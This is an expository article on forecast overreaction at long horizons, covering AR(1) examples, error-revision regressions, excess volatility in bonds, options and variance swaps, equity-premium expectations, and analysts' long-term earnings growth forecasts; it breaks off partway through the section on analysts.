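# Overreaction in long-horizon forecasts, from long-term earnings growth to AI timelines

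## What it means for a forecast to overreact, and where the horizon enters

A forecast overreacts when the forecaster changes it more in response to news than the news warrants. Economists have looked for overreaction in surveys, market prices and laboratory experiments, and in several of these it is stronger the further off the outcome is. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, studied average forecasts of economic growth, inflation, consumption and investment for 89 countries. They found that forecasts for the current year changed too little in response to news, while forecasts for six to ten years ahead overreacted most. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, found in an experiment that overreaction was also stronger for more distant outcomes, and for series that soon return to normal.

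People who rely on a long-term forecast usually have to act long before they can check it. They have only the forecast and its latest change, so if such changes tend to be too large, they should discount part of each one. Ignoring this can cost investors money. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) shows that when analysts raise their forecasts of large American companies' earnings growth over the next three to five years, growth tends to fall short of the forecasts and stock returns tend to be low. The same worry applies to AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, but nobody can yet compare most of those forecasts with outcomes.

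### One example

Suppose a country's economy normally grows by 2% a year, and half of any deviation from that rate lasts into the next year. If it grows by 6% this year, four points above normal, the best forecast for next year is 4%, since two of the four points should remain. The best forecasts for the four years after that are 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% and about 2.1%.

The 2% is the long-run mean, the value the series returns to. The half is the series' persistence, written ρ (rho), which is the share of a deviation from the mean that remains one period later. The forecast horizon is the time between a forecast and its outcome. It is five years for the last figure.

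Now suppose that a forecaster who used to expect 2% for that fifth year sees the 6% and raises the forecast to 3%. This one-point change is the forecast revision. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a negative error means that the forecast was too high. Growth in year five will average about 2.1% across the possible paths of the intervening years, so the expected error is about −0.9 points. An error of that size is harmless for many purposes, but the one-point revision was eight times as large as the eighth of a point that the news warranted.

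The rule behind the example is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

xₜ₊₁ = μ + ρ(xₜ − μ) + εₜ₊₁

Here xₜ is this year's value, μ is the long-run mean and ε is a shock that nobody can foresee. Applying the rule h times, with every future shock set to its average of zero, gives the rational forecast for h years ahead:

Eₜxₜ₊ₕ = μ + ρʰ(xₜ − μ)

A rational forecast is the best possible forecast for someone who knows the process and has seen the data so far. The expected deviation from the long-run mean after h years is today's deviation multiplied by ρ^h. If ρ is one half, only a thirty-second of the deviation is expected to remain after five years, so the rational forecast for year five depends almost entirely on the long-run mean.

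How much a forecaster overreacts by repeating the current 6% as the forecast for year five depends on persistence. If ρ is 0.5, that forecast is 3.9 points too high. If ρ is 0.9, the rational forecast is about 4.4%, so repeating 6% is only 1.6 points too high. If ρ is 1, shocks never fade, so 6% is the right forecast at every horizon and there is no overreaction.

An AR(1) is simpler than a real economy, but it works well enough to illustrate the ideas. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) used one to model professional forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*. Their main findings held when they tried a second-order version, in which a shock can build before it fades.

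### Difference and ratio

The forecaster who says 3% for year five acts as if persistence were about 0.76, because 0.76 to the fifth power is roughly a quarter, and a quarter of the four-point deviation is one point. This is the forecaster's implied persistence, which experimenters can measure directly when they control the series. Suppose the same forecaster applies it at every horizon:

| Years ahead | Rational forecast | Forecast with persistence of 0.76 | Difference (points) | Ratio of the two moves |
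|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 5.03% | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.00% | 4.30% | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.50% | 3.74% | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.13% | 3.00% | 0.88 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.00% | 2.25% | 0.25 | 64 |

Whether this forecaster's overreaction grows with the horizon depends on how it is measured. The ratio of how far the forecast moved from 2% to how far it should have moved grows without limit. The difference between those two movements, in percentage points, peaks at two years and then shrinks toward zero, because even a persistence of 0.76 eventually brings the forecast back to 2%. At the ten-year horizon, the forecast has moved 64 times as far as it should have, but is off by only a quarter of a percentage point.

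Suppose another forecaster gets persistence right but wrongly takes the 6% as a sign that normal growth is now 3%. That forecast is 4.5% for next year, about 3.1% for year five and 3.0% for year ten. It exceeds the rational forecast by half a percentage point at first and by nearly a full point from year five on, so in this case the difference grows as well as the ratio. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, an earlier version of the experimental study. Longer-horizon forecasts depend more on the believed long-run mean, so they suffer more if that belief shifts too readily with recent data.

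So "overreaction grows with the horizon" can be true of either the ratio or the difference and false of the other. The ratio is more useful for deciding how much of a revision to believe, and the difference for deciding whether the error is large enough to change a plan.

### Why nobody can predict a rational forecaster's next revision

The example has a known right answer because it specifies the process. With real forecasts, nobody knows the process for certain or sees everything the forecaster saw, so economists test for a property that any rational sequence of forecasts must have, whatever the process.

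If a forecaster has good reason to expect next year's forecast of an outcome to be higher than this year's, this year's forecast should already reflect that reason. Once it does, only surprises can change the forecast, and the expected revision is zero. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, write that a rational forecaster's successive forecasts of the same event should fluctuate randomly. The forecast error should be unpredictable too. The last forecast, made when the outcome is known, equals the outcome, so today's error is the sum of all the revisions still to come.

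The forecaster who uses a persistence of 0.76 fails this test. Next year growth will be 4% on average, and the forecaster will then predict about 2.7% for the same target year, which will be four years away. An observer can therefore predict a cut of a third of a percentage point before any news arrives. The rational forecast for that year does not change on average.

Underreaction is also common. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions were positively correlated, so an upward revision tended to follow another upward revision. Forecasters who take in news a little at a time would produce this pattern.

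A related test applies to forecasts given as probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define the uncertainty of a belief with probability π as π(1 − π), and its movement as the sum of its squared changes. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In their example, a person waits to see whether two fair coins both land heads. The starting probability is a quarter, so uncertainty falls from 3/16 to zero by the time the result is known, and movement averaged over the four possible sequences of tosses is also 3/16. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, beliefs moved about 20% more than they should have.

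They also prove that for any sequence of forecasts of a quantity such as a growth rate, however wild, there is some process under which a rational person would very probably produce it. Movements in these forecasts have no natural scale, unlike movements in probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. Large swings alone therefore don't prove that a forecast of a quantity overreacts. Showing that requires comparing revisions with later outcomes or knowing something about the process.

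### The error-revision regression

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, supplied the test that most later work uses. Writing Fₜxₜ₊ₕ for the forecast made at time t, it fits a straight line through many pairs of errors and revisions:

xₜ₊ₕ − Fₜxₜ₊ₕ = a + b(Fₜxₜ₊ₕ − Fₜ₋₁xₜ₊ₕ) + residual

The slope b is the error-revision coefficient. A rational forecaster's revisions do not predict the later forecast error, so b should be zero. A negative b indicates overreaction, because outcomes tend to fall short of the forecast after upward revisions and exceed it after downward ones. A positive b indicates underreaction, meaning the forecaster should have revised further.

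In the growth example, an upward revision of one point leads to an average error of −0.875 points, so the slope is −0.875. A forecaster who starts from a sound forecast and moves it k times as far as the news warrants will have a slope of 1/k − 1. Moving it twice as far as warranted gives −0.5, and moving it half as far gives +1. The slope therefore depends on k and has little to do with the size of the error in points.

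The slope tracks the ratio only roughly. Over a long run of years, the forecaster starts each time from a forecast that already contains an earlier mistake. For the forecaster in the table, the slope at five years would then be about −0.67, although the response to the latest figure is still eight times too large. Noise in the forecasts can also make the slope negative when there is no bias, because an accidentally high forecast raises the revision and lowers the error.

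Halperin and Mazlish add a second explanatory variable, the previous forecast of the same outcome:

error = a + β₁ × revision + β₂ × previous forecast + residual

The two coefficients capture two senses of overreaction. A negative β₁ indicates over-revision, meaning that forecasters revise their forecasts too much. A negative β₂ indicates over-extremity, meaning that forecasts that are high for that country and variable tend to be too high, and low ones too low. Positive values mean the reverse. Both coefficients would be zero for rational forecasters, since they know their revision and their previous forecast when they make the new one. Because the two variables are correlated, if the regression included only one of them, its coefficient would include part of the other's effect.

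β₁ and β₂ can have opposite signs. In the 89-country data, β₁ for the current year is 0.16 and β₂ is −0.06, which means these forecasters revise their current-year forecasts too little, yet their high forecasts are still slightly too high on average. Halperin and Mazlish also express the figures relative to what is typical for each country, variable and horizon, so that a country with extreme inflation doesn't dominate the results. A coefficient twice as large at a longer horizon therefore does not mean an error twice as large in percentage points.

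A nonzero slope shows that errors were predictable in hindsight, but not necessarily at the time. Halperin and Mazlish give the case of American short-term interest rates, which mostly fell between 1981 and 2019 while forecasters kept expecting them to be higher than they turned out. Underreaction could produce this record, but so could forecasters who began with a mistaken idea of the normal rate and learned slowly. Misjudged persistence raises a similar problem, and Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, test it in the laboratory as one of three rival models of overreaction. The regression shows that a better-informed user could have improved on the forecasts, but it doesn't explain why the forecasters went wrong.

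### Individuals and the consensus

Many surveys publish only the consensus forecast, which is the mean or median of individual predictions. The consensus can underreact even when nearly every forecaster overreacts.

Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on both individual and consensus forecasts for 22 series, drawn from two American surveys of professional forecasters looking about a year ahead. The slope was negative in 14 series for individuals and positive in 17 for the consensus. Nominal GDP is typical, with a slope of −0.22 for individuals and +0.56 for the consensus.

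Their explanation is that each forecaster has some private information and cannot see anyone else's. Suppose forty forecasters each have a separate noisy reading of a one-point rise in growth. Because the readings are noisy, each forecaster should move by 0.4 of their reading, but each moves by 0.6 instead. The noise cancels in the average, so the consensus rises by 0.6 points. The forty readings together would have justified a rise of nearly a full point, so the consensus has moved too little even though every forecaster overreacted to private news. If the forecasters had been rational, the consensus would have risen even less, by 0.4 points, so a positive slope for the consensus is not evidence that any individual is irrational.

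This pattern has exceptions. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, compared the same stock analysts' forecasts of earnings per share and capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) for the same companies. One year ahead, the earnings forecasts underreacted and the capital expenditure forecasts overreacted, and in both cases individuals and the consensus erred in the same direction. The slope fell for both quantities as the horizon lengthened.

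Averaging, then, tends to hide overreaction. The 89-country data consist entirely of averages, and they show overreaction all the same from two years out.

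## Long-term interest rates and long-dated contracts, 1979 to the 2020s

Economists first studied whether distant expectations move too much by looking at the bond market, where they had prices rather than forecasts. A government pays a long-term interest rate when it borrows for ten years and a short-term rate when it borrows for a few months. According to the expectations theory, the long rate is the average of the short rates that investors expect over the life of the bond, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for holding a long bond. In the simplest version, the term premium never changes, so the long rate moves only when expected short rates do.

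If shocks to short rates fade, this averaging should keep the long rate nearly still. For example, if the one-year rate is normally 3% and jumps to 5%, and half of any gap lasts into the next year, the expected gaps are two points, one point, half a point and so on. They add up to about four points over ten years, so the ten-year rate rises by only 0.4 points. If 90% of the gap lasted into each following year, the rise would be 1.3 points, and if all of it lasted, the rise would be the full two. Any claim that long rates move too much therefore depends on how quickly shocks to short rates fade.

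### Bonds

Shiller concluded in 1979 that long-term interest rates appeared too volatile to fit the theory that they are an average of expected short-term rates. An average of many expected short rates should be smooth, and so should bond prices, which fall when long rates rise. The theory therefore limits how much the return from holding a long bond for a short period can vary, given how much short rates vary, and actual returns varied more than that. A study by Thomas Sargent, also from 1979, seemed to confirm the theory, but Shiller replied that Sargent had tested only some of its implications and had dropped the ones that limit volatility.

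The theory could be defended in two other ways. First, a few decades of data contain few complete swings in interest rates, and volatility tests on small samples tend to show excess volatility even where none exists. Second, the term premium might vary. *On Expectations, Term Premiums and the Volatility of Long-Term Interest Rates* extends Shiller's limit to that case and calculates how much the premium would have to vary to reconcile the volatility with efficient markets.

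Long rates can be too volatile without overreacting to short rates, since something else could be moving them. Gregory Mankiw and Lawrence Summers tested for overreaction directly in a 1984 paper, *Do Long-Term Interest Rates Overreact to Short-Term Interest Rates?*, and concluded that they do not. In *A Simple Account of the Behavior of Long-Term Interest Rates*, Campbell and Shiller found that the long rate had, if anything, underreacted to the short rate, and they stressed the part of its movement that was independent of the short rate.

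One reason may be that shocks to American short rates have faded very slowly for most of the past century. Mankiw and Miron (1986), in *The Changing Behavior of the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, found that the short rate was close to a random walk after the founding of the Federal Reserve, though not before. A random walk has a persistence of 1, so even a large response of long rates does not indicate overreaction. Stock market volatility is a sharper test because it jumps in a crisis and then subsides.

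### Options

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price until a set date. It is worth more when the asset's price is likely to swing widely, so its price reflects how much volatility traders expect before that date, which is called the option's implied volatility. Stein (1989), in *Overreactions in the Options Market*, compared the implied volatilities of shorter-dated and longer-dated options on the S&P 100, an index of large American companies.

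The argument starts from the idea that an option's implied volatility is roughly the average volatility that traders expect over its life. Suppose volatility is normally 20%, traders expect 30% for the coming month, and half of any excess lasts into the next month. A one-month option should then have an implied volatility of 30%. A two-month option covers one month at 30% and one at 25%, so it should stand at 27.5%. A six-month option should stand at about 23.3%, because most of its life falls after the turmoil has passed. In general, when the implied volatility of a one-month option rises by one point, that of an n-month option should rise by

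(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹) / n

where ρ is the monthly persistence. This is less than one whenever ρ is less than one.

Stein compared how much longer-dated options responded to changes in near-term volatility with the response that the past persistence of volatility would justify. The longer-dated options moved too much. When near-term volatility rose, their prices implied that it would stay high for longer than it normally had.

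This conclusion depends on treating option prices as forecasts. Options also insure their owners against turmoil, and sellers charge for that risk. If the charge rises in bad times and falls slowly, the prices of longer options will respond strongly even when everyone forecasts correctly. Lehnert, Lin and Martelin (2016) offer a rational explanation along these lines in *Stein's Overreaction Puzzle*. They point out that rational option prices need not reflect the speed, as estimated from stock returns, at which volatility returns to normal.

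Later evidence on options is mixed too. Hollstein, Prokopczuk and Wese Simen tested whether longer-dated implied variance (the square of volatility) matches the average of the shorter-dated variances that follow. For individual stocks, they could not reject this for the part of variance that comes from the overall market, but strongly rejected it for the company-specific part.

### Testing long prices against short ones

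Giglio and Kelly (2018), in *Excess Volatility*, allow for much of this compensation for risk. Stein had estimated persistence from the behaviour of volatility itself, but they infer it from the prices of short contracts, which already include whatever investors charge for risk. They then test whether the prices of long contracts are consistent with that estimate.

In the simplest case, each contract pays the value of an AR(1) series in one particular month. When the series rises by one unit, the price of the contract for next month should rise by ρ, the price for the month after by ρ², and so on. The slope from regressing the second price on the first, b₂, therefore equals ρ. It also determines how the price for month N should respond to the first price, namely with a slope of b₂ᴺ⁻¹. Comparing this with the actual slope, b_N, gives the variance ratio:

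VR_N = (b_N / b₂ᴺ⁻¹)²

If b₂ is 0.8, the slope for month five should be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If the actual slope were 0.6, the month-five price would move almost one and a half times as far as it should, giving a variance ratio of 2.1.

Real prices depend on more than one underlying series, so Giglio and Kelly use two to four, enough to account for over 99% of the variation in each market. They work mostly with contracts whose payment depends on the total over the contract's whole life, because the predicted variance of a payment in a single distant month shrinks toward zero, and dividing by it would turn tiny price movements into enormous ratios.

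Giglio and Kelly's leading example is the variance swap, a contract that pays according to how much the S&P 500 index fluctuates before it expires. In daily prices from 1995 to 2013, the variance ratio was 1.00 at six months, 1.22 at twelve and 2.15 at twenty-four. Two-year prices therefore swung about 1.5 times as far as short-term prices implied they should. When Giglio and Kelly re-estimated persistence from longer and longer contracts, the estimate kept rising, although it should have stayed the same. Investors priced long contracts as if shocks lasted longer than the prices of short contracts implied.

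The size of the excess varied widely between markets:

| Contract | Longest maturity | Variance ratio there |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury bonds | 15 years | 1.2 |
| Gold futures | About 2 years | 1.5 |
| Crude oil futures | About 2 years | 1.95 |
| Variance swaps on the S&P 500 | 2 years | 2.15 |
| Options on stocks and stock indices | 1.5 to 2.5 years | 1.6 to 4.8, except the Nasdaq at 1.1 |
| Currency options | 2 years | 2.8 to 3.7 |
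| Default insurance on three American banks | 15 years | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| Inflation swaps | 30 years | 6.1 |
| Default insurance on Italy, Russia and Brazil | 30 years | 6.2 to 17.6 |

Treasury bonds, where the debate began, have the smallest excess volatility except for the Nasdaq and JP Morgan, whose variance ratios did not differ significantly from 1. A variance ratio of 1.2 means that fifteen-year bond prices swung only about 10% further than they should have. Much of the excess volatility that Shiller found may therefore have come from changes in compensation for risk, although the two tests use different data and can't be compared directly.

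### Risk premiums and hidden persistence

The method estimates persistence from prices, so it allows for any risk compensation that rises and fades in the same regular way as the underlying series. It can still go wrong if the series behaves differently from the model, for example if it has a hidden component that fades very slowly. Such a component would barely affect short contracts but would move long ones a great deal.

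Giglio and Kelly reply that such a component would make long prices move in ways that short prices could not explain. Yet short prices explain nearly all the movement of long ones, which move in the same direction but too far. Adding components to the model doesn't remove the excess. In variance swaps, the two-year ratio was 5.61 with one component, 2.15 with two and 2.16 with three.

They also simulated markets in which every price was correct but shocks faded more slowly than in their model. Some of these simulations produced ratios of 2 or more, but adding one or two components brought the ratio back close to 1, which did not happen with real prices. Simulations in which persistence varied over time produced ratios no higher than about 1.5.

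If the long contracts were mispriced, traders should have been able to profit by betting that the excess would disappear. In a test on past variance swap prices, such a strategy using eighteen-month contracts earned an average of 23% a year, with risk similar to the stock market's. Adjusting for standard risk factors reduced this only to 21%. The strategy earned nothing in the simulated markets, where no contracts were mispriced.

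These figures leave out trading costs. With costs of 2% on each trade, positions held for one month lost money, while those held for three or six months still did fairly well on average. Costs could explain why the mispricing survives. Giglio and Kelly accept that the profits might instead be a reward for a risk they overlooked. They called the evidence "irreconcilable" with standard models in their working paper, and "difficult to reconcile" with them in the published article.

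### What forecasters expect of interest rates

Surveys avoid part of this problem because a forecaster's expected interest rate includes no payment for bearing risk. *Maturity Increasing Over-reaction and Bond Market Puzzles* (d'Arienzo, 2020) used the Blue Chip survey, in which financial institutions predict the yields on bonds lasting from one to thirty years. A bond's yield is the interest rate an investor earns by buying it at today's price and holding it to the end. The error-revision coefficient was negative for individual forecasters at every maturity, and most negative for twenty- and thirty-year bonds.

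All these forecasts look only two to six months ahead. A forecast of the thirty-year yield predicts the rate investors will charge next quarter for a thirty-year loan, so the result is about the bond's maturity, not the forecast horizon. The thirty-year yield does depend on what investors expect over thirty years, but the survey does not show that forecasts for thirty years ahead overreact.

The survey also covers the long bonds for a shorter period. Forecasts of one- to ten-year yields begin in 1984, those of thirty-year yields in 2000 and those of twenty-year yields in 2004. Forecasters might have overreacted more in the later years, which could explain the difference between maturities. This is less likely given d'Arienzo's second measure of beliefs, which estimates investors' expectations from bond prices. The method requires strong assumptions about how investors value risk. The estimates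 showed underreaction at short maturities and overreaction at long ones, and the overreaction was weaker after 2000.

The most accurate quarter of forecasters showed no detectable bias, while the least accurate quarter overreacted strongly. The median forecast underreacted, as consensus forecasts often do. d'Arienzo then fitted a model of overreacting investors to errors in beliefs estimated from bond prices. The model reproduced more than 80% of the excess volatility of long yields and about 40% of their excess sensitivity to short rates.

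Wang (2019), in *Under- and Overreaction in Yield Curve Expectations*, also found that forecasts of long-term rates overreact, but that forecasts of short-term rates underreact. Wang argues that forecasters underestimate how much the components of interest rates differ in persistence. They expect changes in the term premium to last longer than they do, and changes in the short rate to fade sooner than they do. The second mistake would make long rates respond too little to short rates, which is what Campbell and Shiller found. Wang also shows that banks hold more Treasury bonds when they expect higher returns on them, which suggests that banks act on the beliefs they report in surveys.

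### Expected returns on stocks

Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus (2026), in *Forward Return Expectations*, studied the equity premium, which is the return investors expect from stocks above that of safe government debt. They compared the premium investors expected for a future period with the premium they expected once that period was about to begin. An investor might, for example, expect a 3% premium for July to December when asked in January, but only 2% when asked in July. If beliefs are rational, such changes should be unpredictable. The test doesn't require either forecast to match what stocks went on to earn.

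They worked out expectations from American option prices between 1990 and 2021 and from options on ten foreign stock indices. They also used three American surveys of professional economists, chief financial officers and customers of the investment company Vanguard. In all of them, investors expected higher future premiums when the market was down, and the increase was too large. When American option prices implied a premium one percentage point higher for the six-month period starting six months later, the premium they implied at the start of that period was only 0.67 points higher.

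The corresponding figure was 0.81 for the economists, who forecast over the same periods. It was much lower for the financial officers (0.35) and the Vanguard customers (0.43), whose forecasts covered nine years starting a year later. That fits a bias that grows the further ahead people forecast, but different people answered different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Errors in measuring the first expectation could also push these figures below one. To check, Gandhi and colleagues used only the part of the option-based forecast that moved with a separate forecast for a nearer period, which they expected to be better measured. The American figure rose to 0.73, still well below one. Investors expected too high a premium in bad times and too low a premium in good ones. The average error in the option data was close to zero, so they were not too gloomy overall.

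The financial officers and Vanguard customers made inconsistent forecasts after a fall in the market. They expected poor returns over the next year but unusually good returns in the years after that. They extrapolated past returns at short horizons, while at long horizons they overestimated how long the high premium of a bad period would last.

A higher expected premium lowers stock prices today, because investors will pay less for the same future profits. Gandhi and colleagues attribute part of the price falls in the 2008 financial crisis and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic to exaggerated expectations of future premiums. Their estimates of that part range from 20–25% to more than half.

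Compensation for risk could distort the option-based results here as well, since an option price reflects more than its buyer's forecast. Much of the distortion cancels when one option-based expectation is subtracted from another. The rest depends on how investors price changes in expected returns, which in the main specification are only a tenth as volatile as returns. To explain the errors, the price of this risk would have to vary widely and rise sharply in bad times. Compensation for risk could not explain the survey results at all. Another possible explanation is that investors were right to expect long crises, but central banks then responded more forcefully than they expected. However, surprises in monetary policy explain at most 10% of the variation in the errors.

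## Analysts' long-term growth forecasts for single companies, 1985 to 2019

The price of a stock, like that of an option, depends on both what investors expect and what they charge for bearing risk. But analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings, including growth over the next three to five years, and researchers can compare these with the companies' actual earnings. Economists turned to the forecasts after finding signs that stock prices overshoot.

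### Past winners and losers

De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, reasoned that if investors overreact to news, stocks that have risen or fallen a lot should later move in the opposite direction. They used monthly returns from 1926 to 1982 for stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Every three years they ranked the stocks by their returns relative to the market over the previous three years. They put the 35 best in a winner portfolio and the 35 worst in a loser portfolio, then followed both for another three years.

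On average over sixteen rounds, the losers later beat the market by 19.6% and the winners trailed it by 5.0%, a gap of 24.6 percentage points. Only 5.4 points of the gap had appeared by the end of the first year. When De Bondt and Thaler ranked stocks on a single year's returns, they found no reversal. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) showed that over three to twelve months, recent winners continue to do better than recent losers. The reversal seems to occur only after price moves that have built up over several years.

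Economists disputed for years whether this showed overreaction. Jegadeesh and Titman point out that the long-term losers beat the winners only in Januaries, which is odd if investors are gradually correcting a mistake. Some economists attributed the gap to risk, or to the higher returns that small companies tend to earn. De Bondt and Thaler had found that the winners were riskier by the usual measure, beta, which is how strongly a stock moves with the market (1.37 for winners and 1.03 for losers). But they had estimated beta from the years before the portfolios were formed. A company whose share price has collapsed has more debt relative to the value of its shares, so its shares may have become riskier since.

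Chopra, Lakonishok and Ritter (1991), in *Measuring Abnormal Performance*, found that extreme losers beat extreme winners by 5–10% a year over the following five years, even after adjusting for company size and beta. The effect was much stronger among small companies. It also appeared in the few days around quarterly earnings announcements, when investors learn whether their expectations were right.

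None of this reveals what anyone had forecast. De Bondt and Thaler suspected that investors had been too gloomy about the losers' future earnings, as they explain in *Do Analysts Overreact?* (2012). In 1990 they tested the idea on analysts, by fitting a line through forecast and actual changes in companies' earnings per share:

actual change = a + b × forecast change + residual

If the forecast changes are the right size on average, b is 1. For forecasts one year ahead, b was about 0.65, meaning that each extra dollar of forecast change came with only 65 cents of actual change. For forecasts two years ahead, b was 0.46, so the forecasts were too extreme at both horizons and more so at the longer one. The result is evidence of over-extremity because the test compares each forecast with the company's latest earnings and ignores the analyst's previous forecast. Noise in the forecasts would also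 pull b below 1.

### How analysts forecast long-term growth

Most research on horizons longer than two years relies on LTG, the forecast of a company's yearly earnings growth over the next three to five years. The data service IBES (the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System) surveys analysts in the middle of each month, and its LTG figures begin in December 1981. It defines LTG as the expected yearly increase in operating earnings over the company's next full business cycle. Each analyst gives a single percentage for the whole period, and researchers usually take the mean or median for each company. Bordalo and colleagues note in their study of the whole market that it isn't obvious whether the percentage is a compound rate or a simple average of yearly rates.

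LTG is a growth rate, so it depends on the starting level of earnings. A company whose earnings are temporarily low should have a high LTG, because a recovery to normal counts as growth. A company that is losing money can also have an LTG, but its actual growth rate can't be calculated from negative starting earnings, so studies of LTG errors leave such companies out.

The forecast period also moves forward with the date of the forecast. A four-year forecast from the end of 2000 covers 2001 to 2004, and one from the end of 2001 covers 2002 to 2005. A change in LTG therefore differs slightly from a forecast revision, which updates a forecast of the same outcome. Even a rational analyst can expect to lower a fast-growing company's LTG later, as its growth returns to normal. But that analyst's forecast errors would still be unpredictable, so errors are a better test of rationality than changes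 in LTG.

### The return gap

In *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (1996), Rafael La Porta sorted stocks by analysts' long-term growth forecasts and compared their later returns. Between 1982 and 1991, the stocks with the lowest forecasts earned about 20 percentage points a year more than those with the highest. La Porta concluded that analysts, and investors who follow them or think like them, were too optimistic about companies with fast-growing earnings and too pessimistic about companies in decline.

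Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, repeated the exercise with more than twenty further years of data. La Porta was one of them. Each December from 1981 to 2015 they divided American stocks into ten groups by LTG, with about 236 stocks in each. The two extreme groups differed in much more than their forecasts:

| | Lowest LTG | Highest LTG |
|---|---|---|
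| Forecast earnings growth per year | 4% | 38% |
| Years on the stock market | 27.5 | 6.8 |
| Share of companies losing money | 12% | 31% |
| Beta | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| Average return in the following year | 15% | 3% |

The gap in returns was about 14 points in the years up to 1997 and 12 points after that, so it persisted after La Porta published it. But it was far from steady, as high-LTG stocks swung wildly around the internet boom and crash of 1998 to 2001. Over the whole period, the gap is only a little more than twice its standard error.

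High-LTG stocks moved more with the market than low-LTG stocks (they had higher betas) and did worse in downturns, so they should have earned higher returns for their greater risk. However, the gap in returns becomes statistically insignificant after controlling for profitability, since high-LTG companies tend to be unprofitable and unprofitable companies have had low returns in general. This doesn't explain why unprofitable companies have low returns. Investors might accept lower returns from them for some reason unrelated to beta, or they might overprice companies that promise large profits later.

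If investors knowingly accepted low returns on high-LTG stocks, analysts should have expected low returns on them. Bordalo and colleagues calculated analysts' expected returns over the next twelve months from their published price targets, and found somewhat higher expected returns for companies with higher LTG (a correlation of 0.23).

For a sharper test, Bordalo and colleagues measured each stock's return relative to the market over the three days around each quarterly earnings report, or twelve days a year. Compensation for risk should build up over the whole year, so little of it should fall on those days. In the years before companies entered the high-LTG group, their stocks did well around announcements because earnings beat investors' expectations. After they entered, announcement returns were low, especially in the first year. The low-LTG group showed a weaker, opposite pattern. Investors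 seem to have shared the analysts' hopes and given them up as results came in.

In 1997, Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan found no systematic evidence that investors simply projected companies' past growth forward. Investors did seem to take analysts' growth forecasts at face value when pricing stocks, which could explain more than half of the extra return from buying out-of-favour stocks. In a sample much like La Porta's, low-LTG stocks returned 15 percentage points more than high-LTG stocks.

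### Growth before and after a high forecast

The high-LTG companies' reputation for growth was mostly deserved. In the three years before they entered the group, their earnings per share rose by 56% on average, while those of the low-LTG companies fell by 8%. Analysts raised LTG as companies reported higher earnings. Once a company was in the high group, its earnings growth slowed and analysts lowered their forecasts, mostly within the first year. Earnings in the low-LTG group recovered. After three years, analysts still expected the high group to grow faster than the low group, but by a much smaller margin.

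Analysts expected the earnings of companies in the high-LTG group to grow by an average of 39% a year over the five years after they entered it. Actual growth averaged 11%, compared with 8% for all other companies. Analysts correctly expected the high-LTG companies to grow faster than the rest, but greatly overestimated the difference. These averages include only companies with positive earnings at both the start and end of the five years. About 40% of the high-LTG companies had left the stock market by then, some presumably because they failed, so the 11% figure may be too high.

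In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok found that few companies had sustained high growth for long, which makes such forecasts hard to meet. They also found that long-term earnings growth persisted no more than would be expected by chance, and that analysts' growth forecasts were too optimistic and did little to help predict which companies would grow.

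Bordalo and colleagues find some basis for the analysts' optimism. Companies that went on to grow by 40–60% a year, although rare, were more common in the high-LTG group than among other companies. But an analyst who could not tell which companies these would be should have given most high-LTG companies a forecast near the group's average growth of 11%. Instead, analysts' forecasts clustered around rates that only these few companies reached.

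Analysts cut LTG for companies in the high group even when the latest earnings beat expectations, which is evidence against the idea that they raise forecasts after good surprises and lower them only after bad ones. The cuts alone do not show overreaction, because a rational analyst would also expect unusually fast growth to slow. Analysts seem to know that fast growth fades, but to underestimate how much.

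### Errors and revisions

Bordalo and colleagues tested for overreaction directly by regressing the error in each company's LTG on the preceding change in LTG. They tried changes over one, two and three years, and measured actual growth over three, four and five years. The regressions compare companies within the same year, so optimism about the whole stock market does not drive the results.

| Change in LTG over the past | Slope, growth over 3 years | Slope, growth over 4 years | Slope, growth over 5 years |
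|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| 2 years | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| 3 years | −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.31 |

All the slopes are negative, and only the first is too small to distinguish from zero. If one company's LTG has risen by ten points over the past three years and another's has not changed over the same period, the first company's growth over the next three years falls short of its forecast by about 2.9 points more than the second's. This overreaction appears even in consensus forecasts, which usually hide overreaction by individuals.

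Changes in long-term growth (LTG) forecasts over two or three years predict forecast errors better than changes over one year. Analysts' excess optimism seems to build up over several years of good results. Similarly, De Bondt and Thaler found that prices reversed only after moves lasting longer than a year.

Bordalo and colleagues then fitted a model of overreacting analysts to these slopes and to the behaviour of companies' earnings. It implies that analysts react about twice as much to news as they should. The researchers did not use stock returns to fit the model, but when they assumed that investors share the analysts' beliefs, it produced a return gap of 9 points, compared with 12 in the data. The model matched the forecasts less well. Its average LTG for the high group was 22.5%, while real analysts predicted 39%.

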